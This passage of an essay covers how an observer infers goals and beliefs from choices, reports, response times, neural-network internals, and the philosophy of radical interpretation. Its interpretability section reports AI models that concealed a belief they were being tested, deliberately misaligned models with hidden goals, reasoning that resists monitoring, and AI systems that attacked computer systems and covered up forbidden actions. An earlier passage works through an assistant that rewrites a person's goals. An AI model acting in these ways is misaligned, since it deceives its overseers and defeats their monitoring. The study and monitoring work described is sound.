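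Suppose we could read the procedure she follows. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* one half, she seems to want Bob. The normative assumption is that someone who works out their chance of winning and calls when it is high is trying to win. Inferring her goal this way also requires knowing that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is one, which is hard to establish in a program and much harder in a brain.

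Another candidate is that goals someone else has installed in a person, by manipulation or brain surgery, don't count as that person's own. Suppose an assistant can leave a person alone, which scores 10 by their present goals, or give them new goals that are very easy to satisfy. The altered life scores 9 by the old goals and 30 by the new. If the assistant gives probability $\varepsilon$ to the new goals being genuine once installed, it will prefer to alter the person when

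$$30\varepsilon + 9(1 - \varepsilon) > 10,$$

which is when $\varepsilon$ is above about 5%. The assistant can also search for whichever new goals make this sum largest. So a normative assumption that is only probably true may not be enough, and this one has to hold almost with certainty.

### How wrong can the model be?

Skalse and Abate think nobody will ever have a model of human behaviour that is free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They therefore ask how far real behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred rewards go wrong, and derive necessary and sufficient conditions. Let $f(r)$ be the policy that the observer expects from an agent with reward function $r$, and $f^*(r)$ the policy that such an agent really follows. The observer is safe if

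$$f(r_1) = f^*(r_2) \quad \text{implies that } r_1 \text{ and } r_2 \text{ rank all policies the same way.}$$

A wrong noise scale passes this test. A wrong discount factor does not, and here unlimited data make things worse. With the correct factor of 0.5, the rewards that fit the retirement data include the true ones. With a factor of 0.9, the same data give

$$r_{\text{go}} + 9r_B - 10r_{\text{stay}} = 7.39,$$

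and the true rewards of 1, 0 and 0 don't satisfy it. The observer has ruled out the right answer and will become more certain of this as the record grows.

Small errors can also reverse a conclusion. If someone would choose tea over coffee 51% of the time, but a habit missing from the model lowers this to 49%, the observer will infer the opposite preference. On a scale that ignores the size of rewards, the true and inferred reward functions are as far apart as possible. The mistake matters little if the person hardly cares which they drink. But people also choose almost at random when a decision is important and they find it hard to judge, and the observer can't tell these cases apart from the record of choices.

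Wrong assumptions about a person's circumstances can be as serious as wrong assumptions about their mind. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) on observers who are wrong about which options a person had, an error that can be catastrophic. For example, if a canteen had run out of cake, a person's choice of soup is no evidence of which they prefer.

Chan and colleagues (2021) tested reward inference with many models of human bias from behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate report that in these experiments a wrong model of the person could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model could reduce them. This is more encouraging than the worst-case results, which concern the least favourable reward functions and environments. But an observer can't learn from these experiments how accurate a particular model is. Checking it against the person's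 true rewards would require knowing them already, in which case there would be no need to infer them.

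## Evidence beyond choices: reports, response times and internal states

An observer who can't check a model of someone against their true goals can still look for evidence other than choices. People can say what they believe, and they take longer over some decisions than others. Researchers can also read the internal states of a computer program. Any of this evidence may distinguish between models that explain the choices equally well, but the observer again needs an assumption, this time about how the new evidence relates to goals and beliefs.

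### Asking people what they believe

The umbrella carrier's choices showed that the probability of rain times the cost of getting wet was 2. If the carrier says that the probability of rain is 0.5, the cost of getting wet must be 4, and if they say 0.1, it must be 20. An honest report of the probability therefore identifies the cost, which observing the same choice on more mornings could not do. Economists have traditionally inferred beliefs from bets. However, in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, Tsakas (2021) cites a 2004 article by Manski on how much good estimates of people's beliefs matter for explaining behaviour and designing policy, and notes that such estimates have to rely heavily on what people report.

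An error in a person's reported beliefs causes an error in the goals inferred from their choices. For example, someone who carries an umbrella and thinks the probability of rain is 0.1, but reports 0.2, will seem to mind getting wet half as much as they do.

Experimenters try to prevent this by paying for accuracy. Under one common rule, a person who reports probability $p$ wins a fixed prize with probability $1 - (1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $1 - p^2$ if it doesn't. Paying in chances of a prize, and not in money, means that the person's attitude to risk doesn't affect the best report. If the prize is worth the same either way, the best report is the person's true belief $\mu$. If it is worth $w$ times as much when the event happens, the best report satisfies

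$$\frac{p}{1-p} = w \times \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

A paid report is a bet, so a stake in the outcome distorts it in the same way. The Democrat who thinks the election is even but values money one and a half times as much after a Democratic win would report 60%, and the wife would report 90%.

Tsakas shows that one extra question can reveal whether the reported probability is too high or too low. The experimenter picks an action that would make the event more likely, such as a donation to the Democratic campaign, and asks the person to choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both the prize and the donation, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation. The donation has an even chance in both, so wanting it for its own sake doesn't affect the choice. The tosses differ only in whether the prize comes with the donation, which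 makes a Democratic victory more likely. Someone who prefers the first toss must value the prize more after a Democratic victory, and so must have reported too high a probability.

The test doesn't require an estimate of how much the donation helps, but if the effect is small, the two tosses are worth nearly the same. Suppose the donation raises the Democrat's probability of victory from 50% to 52%. The first toss is then worth 0.630 and the second 0.625, in units of what the prize is worth after a defeat. Anyone whose choices are even slightly noisy would pick each toss about half the time.

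The test also depends on why people misreport. Tsakas lists several explanations from psychology, including self-image and "cheerleading" for one's own side, and treats them all as cases in which the person has a stake in the event. But someone who enjoys announcing that their party will win gets that pleasure from the report itself, whether or not the party wins. They could value the prize equally if the party wins or loses, and so be indifferent between the coin tosses. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that they had told the truth.

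### Identifying a belief through a proxy

In later work, Tsakas recovers the belief itself by asking about something else. Suppose the paralysed husband is eligible for a trial of a promising drug. His wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo, but not which he got. The experimenter asks her two questions, with payment for accuracy:

- If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug? She says 0.80.
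- If he stays paralysed, how likely is it that he had the drug? She says 0.40.

She has no reason to distort either answer. Each question concerns only one state of her husband's health, and within that state a dollar is worth the same to her whether he had the drug or the placebo.

Let $x$ be her probability that he recovers, now that he is in the trial. Her two answers have to average out to the 50% chance of getting the drug, so

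$$0.80\,x + 0.40\,(1 - x) = 0.50,$$

which gives $x = 0.25$. Multiplying out gives her probability for every combination:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A placebo shouldn't change his chances, so she believes he is as likely to recover without the trial as with the placebo. That probability is 0.05/0.50, or 0.10. Her insurance choice then shows that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

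Tsakas calls the drug assignment a proxy and sets four conditions. First, the agent must have no stake in the proxy once the main outcome is known. This fails if the drug has lasting side effects, because the wife would then care which treatment her husband had even after he recovered. Second, some value of the proxy must leave the agent's original belief unchanged. Third, the agent must accept the announced probabilities. Fourth, the agent must think that the proxy and the outcome are related, since otherwise the two answers would be equal and any $x$ would fit. If the first condition holds, an observer can test the fourth from choices. The observer can sometimes use choices to refute the other three, but never to confirm them.

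The method is still an improvement, because the experimenter can choose the proxy. Nobody can stop the wife from caring about her husband's health, but a drug with side effects can be replaced by a different proxy. Tsakas suggests telling her that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions mean nothing. Another possibility is a harmless gene related to recovery that half of all men carry. The gene was there all along, so her original belief is the overall figure $x$. The same answers of 0.80 and 0.40 would then mean a belief of 0.25 instead of 0.10.

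The calculation is sensitive to small errors. If each of her answers in the drug trial could be off by 0.05, the inferred belief could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.19. The questions are also hard because she must reason backwards from an outcome to its possible cause, and the method assumes that she does this using Bayes' rule. Tsakas notes that an experimenter could correct for other ways of updating, but would need more data to learn how the person updates.

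### How long a choice takes

People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close, and longer to choose between two colours they like almost equally. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) traces the first finding to a 1967 experiment and the second to one from 1937. The usual explanation is that the brain gathers evidence about the options until it clearly favours one, which takes longer when their values are close. This is a little paradoxical, because people spend the most time on decisions where choosing the worse option makes the least difference.

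Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this regularity to fix a weakness in models of noisy choice. Someone who picks tea over coffee 60% of the time may still value coffee more on average, if they like tea slightly more on most days and coffee much more on the rest. We can't infer from choice frequencies which option has the higher average value without some assumption about the noise, such as that it is symmetric.

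Response times can rule this out. Suppose that on each occasion the person has a momentary difference in value $D$ between tea and coffee, chooses tea if $D$ is positive, and chooses faster the further $D$ is from zero. Very strong momentary preferences for coffee would then show up as very fast choices of coffee. The observer sets a time limit $t$ and counts how often the person has chosen each drink within it. If tea is at least level with coffee for every possible limit, tea has at least as high an average value. In symbols, let $p$ be the overall share of tea choices, and let $F_{\text{tea}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{coffee}}(t)$ be the shares of each kind of choice made by time $t$. The condition is

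$$p\,F_{\text{tea}}(t) \ge (1-p)\,F_{\text{coffee}}(t) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

The proof is short. A choice of tea within time $t$ means that $D$ was above some threshold $v$, and a choice of coffee within the same time means that $D$ was below $-v$. The condition therefore says that $D$ is at least as likely to be above $v$ as below $-v$, for every $v$. The average of $D$ is

$$\int_0^\infty \left[\Pr(D > v) - \Pr(D < -v)\right] dv,$$

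which can't be negative if the expression in brackets never is.

Two people who both choose tea 60 times out of 100 can therefore give different results:

| Time limit | First person: tea | First person: coffee | Second person: tea | Second person: coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 seconds | 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If tea is also the more common choice within every time limit between these, the first person prefers tea. The second person's fast choices are mostly coffee, so the observer can't tell which drink that person prefers.

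The observer needs to know only that larger differences in value make choices faster and that this relation is the same for both options, not how fast the choice is for a given difference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the test gives the right answer whenever the noise is symmetric, so an observer who believes in softmax choice can use it too. It also works for the standard psychological models in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary. Response times can vary randomly without invalidating the test if the variation comes from an independent source and doesn't systematically reverse the relation between value and speed.

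With symmetric noise, response times can reveal a preference between two options that the person has never chosen between. Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea 80% of the time and coffee over juice 90% of the time. Let $d$ be how much more the person values coffee than tea on average. By symmetry, the momentary difference is above $2d$ as often as it is below 0, which is 20% of the time. The fastest 20 of every 80 coffee choices are therefore the ones where the difference was above $2d$, and the slowest of these shows how long the person takes to choose when the difference is exactly $2d$. For coffee against juice, the corresponding time is the slowest of the fastest 10 of every 90 coffee choices. If the time for tea is longer than the time for juice, tea is closer to coffee in value, so the person prefers tea to juice. The choice frequencies alone would justify this conclusion only if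 the noise had the same shape in both comparisons.

The test depends heavily on the assumption that speed measures strength of preference, as an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues shows. A person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 20 with a probability of 1 in 20. Their taste for risk varies from day to day, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues calculate that the gamble has the higher average utility, by 0.05, on a scale where the sure payment always has a utility of 1. If winning 20 always had a utility of 1 instead, the sure payment would have the higher average, by about the same amount. The person's choices don't determine which scale is right, so an observer who wants to average over days needs another basis for choosing one, such as the assumption that equally strong preferences take equally long. On the first scale,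 the fastest choices would all be gambles even though the person chose the sure payment more often overall, so the test would give no answer, but it would at least stop an observer from concluding that the person prefers the sure payment.

Habits are a more practical problem, because someone who reaches for coffee without thinking will choose it quickly, and an observer who judges preference by speed will mistake the habit for a strong preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate this inference.

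Response times also can't resolve most of the ambiguities that come from planning and belief. Going is better than staying by 0.20 for both retirement agents, so if speed depends only on this difference, they will take equally long to decide. The same is true of the umbrella carriers, for whom taking the umbrella is better by 1. Response times do add information about the noise, which is useful to an observer whose main doubt is whether the softmax formula is right.

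### Reading a model's internal states

An observer would have to look at how agents arrive at their values to tell apart those whose values differ by the same amount. Brain recordings cover only a small sample of cells, but a researcher can read every number inside an artificial neural network and change any of them to see the effect.

A test in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows why evidence beyond choices can be useful. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a set with two possible answers each. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. The sentence might have changed which answers the model identified as correct, or the model might still have identified the right answers but not given them. The score doesn't distinguish these explanations, since guessing would also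 get about half of the questions right.

The researchers found that internal features associated with harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. When they weakened a single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%, although the harmful sentence was still there. The model therefore still had what it needed to answer correctly, which counts against a lasting change in its beliefs. But this doesn't show that the model planned to deceive, because a model that stops attending to the correct answer may never reach the point of deciding to hide it. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

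More recent tools translate internal states into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model. The first learns to describe a list of internal activations in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activations from the description. Both are rewarded for an accurate reconstruction. The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested will get the same test results as one that always behaves well.

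Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned, so the researchers can check the agents' answers. Agents that could read the translated activations did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is good evidence that internal states make a hidden goal easier to find, but it doesn't show that behaviour alone could never reveal the goal. If a goal changes a model's answer to even one question, an auditor who asked that question would see the effect, but finding the question might require searching through an enormous number of others.

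The translations also have an identification problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true. If the first copy always wrote "cat" for dog and the second always read "cat" as dog, the reconstruction would be equally accurate, just as negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged. Both copies start from a model that uses words in their ordinary senses, which makes such a code less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

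### Many explanations of the same network

Even a complete record of a network's internal states can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of evidence would single out one algorithm and one place in the network where it runs. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true.

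Researchers removed different parts of a neural network and found 85 remaining circuits that still computed the function perfectly. For each circuit, they counted the ways of reading its neurons as logical operations that were consistent with the neurons' activity. The average was 535.8, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. A place counted as a match only if changing a step of the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They found matches for both algorithms, in a total of 159 places. Intervening on a system is usually the best way to choose between explanations of it, but here many explanations were still consistent with the results.

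The median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding functions beyond about four didn't reduce it further. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

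These totals overstate the problem for some purposes, such as finding out which algorithm the network uses, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. The algorithm would have been identifiable if all the remaining explanations had agreed on it, but in this network both candidate algorithms fitted perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may not be representative. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problem in three real language models with one to two billion parameters each. The models answered two-step questions, such as a riddle whose intermediate answer is Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and whose final answer is Scar, the villain. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those they had when the model answered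 a question about the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, whereas replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons and found that a few neurons were often enough to change the answer. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. Someone who monitored only one of these subsets could therefore miss the same change caused by the other.

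In a second experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a smaller model that helped it name capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had for a question about a different country changed almost nothing, so they carried no detectable information about the question. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed whatever the question was. An observer who had only set them to zero could easily have concluded that they stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

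### Monitoring without a full explanation

Researchers at the large AI companies have become less interested in explaining neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described how their team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety within 18 months.

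One reason is that a model's words are becoming a less complete record of its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

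A monitor for such cases only has to answer a narrow question, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. It can do so even if thousands of explanations of the whole network remain. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activations directly.

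## Whether there is a fact about which equivalent model is right

Karl steps back onto the kerb whenever a bus comes. He may want to live and do what will keep him alive, or he may want to die and always do whatever serves his goals worst. Negating both a planner and its reward function leaves the policy unchanged, so these two readings predict the same choices in every possible situation, including what Karl would say if asked why he stepped back.

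One reading might be right even if nobody could tell which by watching Karl. Philosophers then say that the evidence underdetermines his goal. Or there might be no fact about which reading is right, in which case his goal is indeterminate. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help Karl, because a helper can be wrong about a goal that is merely underdetermined.

The philosopher David Lewis introduced Karl in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), though the bus was not part of his example. Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about Karl, including what he would do in other circumstances. The question is whether and how those facts determine what Karl believes and wants. Whether a real observer could find out is a separate question.

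### Quine's rabbit

W. V. O. Quine asked the same question about language. A translator hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit part" also fits, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached parts of it, such as an ear. Pointing at more rabbits doesn't settle which translation is right, since the speaker will agree to "gavagai" on the same occasions under both.

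As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine meant that there is no right translation, not that it is hard to discover. He held that a subject has facts only if the physical facts fix them, and that the only physical facts that bear on translation are how speakers are disposed to behave. In a passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he dismisses the usual view of meaning as "the myth of a museum", in which meanings are the exhibits and words are their labels.

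If we extend this argument from words to goals, nothing in Karl's mind corresponds to the label "wants to live", and neither reading is the true one. The argument is weakest where it considers only behaviour. Karl's brain is physical too, so someone could accept the rest of Quine's reasoning and still expect the brain to settle the question. A mistake about Karl also does more harm than a mistake about the rabbit, because a helper who acts on the wrong reading will push Karl into the road, while a translator who hands over a rabbit hands over its parts as well.

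### What it takes to want something

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter can't know a speaker's beliefs in advance, and so has to work out beliefs and meanings together. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter looks for an interpretation that makes the person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023), Davidson seems to have treated such principles as a definition, so that having certain beliefs and desires just means being open to this kind of interpretation. On that definition, a creature that always did what served its supposed goals worst would have no goals, so the perverse reading of Karl fails.

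Lewis reached a similar conclusion with two principles. Rationalization requires that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. Charity requires that they be roughly the ones we would have had in his place, including the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and upbringing. Lewis thought that such principles partly define the words "belief" and "desire", so anyone who says that a man who always avoids death "wants to die" has misused the word "wants". Elliott stresses that Lewis required only a modest degree of rationality. The principles therefore allow that a person took the cake because it was at eye level, but they rule out an interpretation in which everything a population does is a mistake.

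One objection is that charity measures Karl by the interpreter's opinions. Lewis admitted this and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a fair answer when both parties are human. It is less helpful when we interpret a firm or a program, since it is unclear what we would want in its position.

McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that if interpretation were inherently charitable, sceptical worries about whether we know anything of the external world or other minds could not arise, and plainly they do. This is an objection to assuming that people's beliefs are mostly true. It does not support the perverse reading, which gives Karl true beliefs about buses and fails because it has him act against his desires.

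### A perverse reading of a rational man

Requiring rationality is not enough, however, as Lewis showed in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Suppose Karl gives money to a distant charity and will never learn what it does with the money. On a sensible interpretation, he thinks it will probably feed children and values that. Now swap the two possibilities, moving each probability along with its value:

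| What the money does | Sensible: probability | Sensible: value | Swapped: probability | Swapped: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds children | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −20 |
| Buys weapons | 0.1 | −20 | 0.9 | 10 |

The expected value of giving is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$ under both interpretations. If not giving is worth 0, Karl gives in both cases and is perfectly rational. But the swapped Karl thinks he is probably buying weapons and is glad about it. The same swap works for any two possibilities that would give Karl the same evidence and involve the same behaviour, so no experiment on Karl can show which interpretation is right.

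Lewis therefore added "principles of humanity", which favour interpretations that give people attitudes reasonable for someone who has lived their life. Elliott quotes one of Lewis's examples, that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. These principles serve the same purpose as the normative assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann call for, but Lewis considered them part of what "belief" and "desire" mean.

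In 1974 Lewis wrote that if you prove that two different interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo, acknowledging that it was a statement of faith. But he accepted indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises are equally good, and suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that when the best interpretations tie, a person's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that those interpretations conflict. So Lewis's theory rules out Karl's death wish, but it may not decide whether the bidder in the chocolate auction has an anchoring bias or enjoys naming a price close to the number just mentioned.

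### Patterns and errors

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts from a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits, and Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description like this. Beliefs and desires are real in this sense. Anyone can use them to predict that a person will duck an oncoming brick, but nobody could do so by tracing light from the brick to the eye and signals from the eye to the muscles. Bellot and colleagues take a similar view when they describe a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. That description helps to predict the bear's behavior without specifying how its brain works.

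Two rival interpretations of a person's behaviour can describe equally real patterns. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently and each treat their own failed predictions as noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Jones may have predicted better on other occasions, and their long-run records may be equally good. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact that makes one of them right about what Ella believes.

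A footnote comes closer to Karl's case, with two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors. Suppose a machine turns 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 into 2, and 2.8 into 3. One person takes it to be a machine for rounding down that gets 2.8 wrong. The other takes it to be a machine for rounding to the nearest whole number that gets 2.6 wrong. Dennett's view is that the question of which machine it really is has no answer. (One could also describe a machine that never errs and rounds up from 2.7, just as one can describe any person as fully rational.)

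On each of the two readings of the rounding machine, there is one error in four, while on the perverse reading of Karl, everything he does is an error. The perverse reading still compresses his behaviour nearly as well as the sensible one, since it needs only two extra minus signs, so Dennett has little reason to reject it on compression alone. But *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) points out that Dennett's method is to predict behaviour by assuming that the agent is rational. We can use the perverse reading to predict Karl only by working out what a rational man who wanted to live would do and then describing that in reverse, so it contains no pattern that is missing from the sensible reading.

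Perhaps the two readings don't disagree. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett thought the analogy was poor because rival interpretations could differ much more than that, as Brown's and Jones's do. But the analogy fits Karl's case rather well. If "wants" in the perverse reading only means "gives a high score to something and then avoids it", both readings describe the same man in different notation. They conflict only if "wants" has its ordinary meaning in both.

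### Causes inside the head

Realists about mental states think that beliefs and desires are inner causes of behaviour. Dennett's example of a strong realist is Jerry Fodor, who holds that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a language of thought. On this view, two agents who always behave alike can have different goals if different processes produce their behaviour. Someone who looks forward to retirement would then have different goals from someone who acts on the log-policy reward, because only the first calculates anything about the future.

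It helps less in Karl's case. Suppose a signal in his brain grows stronger as the bus approaches and makes him step back. The signal is alarm on the sensible reading, and a longing that the rest of his brain thwarts on the perverse one. It has the same causes and effects either way, so a realist needs some further account of what makes an inner state a desire for one thing rather than its opposite.

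Lewis, who was also a realist in this sense, had such an account. He held that an inner state is a desire for something because of the role it typically plays in creatures of that kind. The postscripts compare Karl to a mass-produced calculator. If a certain hardware state normally means that register 17 holds a particular number, it means the same in a defective calculator where the state has unusual effects. Similarly, if Karl had the inner state that in other people is a wish to die, but a fault in his brain made it move him out of danger, he would want to die and fail to act on it. The perverse reading could therefore be true of one unusual man, but not of people in general, because then the state would no longer have the role that makes it a wish to die. An observer could check whether it is true of Karl by comparing his brain with other people's, provided that human brains are similar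 enough to compare. Lewis allowed that they might not be.

### Preferences in economics

Economists have long disagreed about whether preferences are in the mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers based on the consistency of their choices rather than on utility as a psychological quantity. On the strictest version of this view, "Karl prefers the kerb to the road" means only that he chooses the kerb when he could choose either. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer later defended a "mindless" economics, in which discoveries about the brain cannot refute a model because the model is only about choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, among others, replies that preferences are mental evaluations, which lead to choices only in combination with beliefs.

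If preferences summarise choices, the perverse reading of Karl makes no sense, because nobody can consistently choose against a preference that consists of those choices. But this definition also makes it impossible to describe some ordinary mistakes. The driver who wrongly thinks the back road is slow counts as preferring the main road, just like the driver who dislikes narrow lanes. This notion of preference is good enough for most traffic forecasts, but an economist who wants to say that a new road sign would make drivers better off needs a richer one, or a separate assumption that people choose what is good for them.

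Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, considers this view as applied to bets, where a person's beliefs and desires just are the ones that make their choices maximise expected utility. Theorems like Savage's seem to support it by deriving a unique belief from choices. Elliott argues that they don't, because they describe choices in terms that Lewis excludes from behaviour. For Lewis, Karl's behaviour includes the movement of his fingers but not the fact that he is signing a cheque. Describing the paralysed man's wife as buying insurance against his not recovering already ascribes some beliefs to her.

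### Angels that push particles

Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares equivalent sets of preferences to general relativity and a theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can favour either theory, so a physicist who starts out thinking the angel theory is a million times less likely will always think so. The difference doesn't matter, because engineers could use the angel theory and get the same answers.

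As with the negated pair, evidence can't separate equivalent sets of preferences, but it matters which set an assistant acts on. A comment on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. An assistant might conclude that they would rather not drink it but can't wake up without it, and so help them to cut down. By similar reasoning, it might conclude that people who avoid heroin are making a mistake, because once they had tried it, they would behave as though they wanted it.

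The discussion there also mentions an exception. Someone who cared about angels might act differently if they believed the angel theory, perhaps to give the angels a rest, even though the theory predicts nothing new. So physicists can ignore the choice between the two theories only because no one cares about the differences between them, but people do care what Karl wants.

### A difference of value?

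One could reply that the disagreement about Karl is then about values. Both sides know everything he would do and differ only about how to treat him. On this view, "Karl really wants to live" expresses a decision to pull him away from the bus. Armstrong and Mindermann lean toward this view when they compare their result to Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be.

Most people think a helper should give some weight to what Karl wants, which makes his wants a reason to treat him one way rather than another. But if the reply were right and a claim about his wants were only a decision about how to treat him, it could not also be the reason for that decision. A helper who pushed him under the bus would then have unusual values but would not have misunderstood him, which is hard to believe.

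There may also be facts about Karl that his choices don't reveal. He might feel relieved or disappointed when he steps back from the bus. A defender of the perverse reading can relabel the relief as disappointment, but then it is no longer clear that the word "disappointment" means anything. Lewis's account does better here because it explains why the relabelling is a mistake about Karl. It does not explain why anyone should give people what they want, which is a question of value on any account.

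The reply is more convincing for people whose desires really conflict. In the evening, a coffee drinker may ask a friend to hide the coffee, then demand it back in the morning. The friend can know exactly how strong each wish is, what causes it and how long it will last, and still have to decide which to respect.
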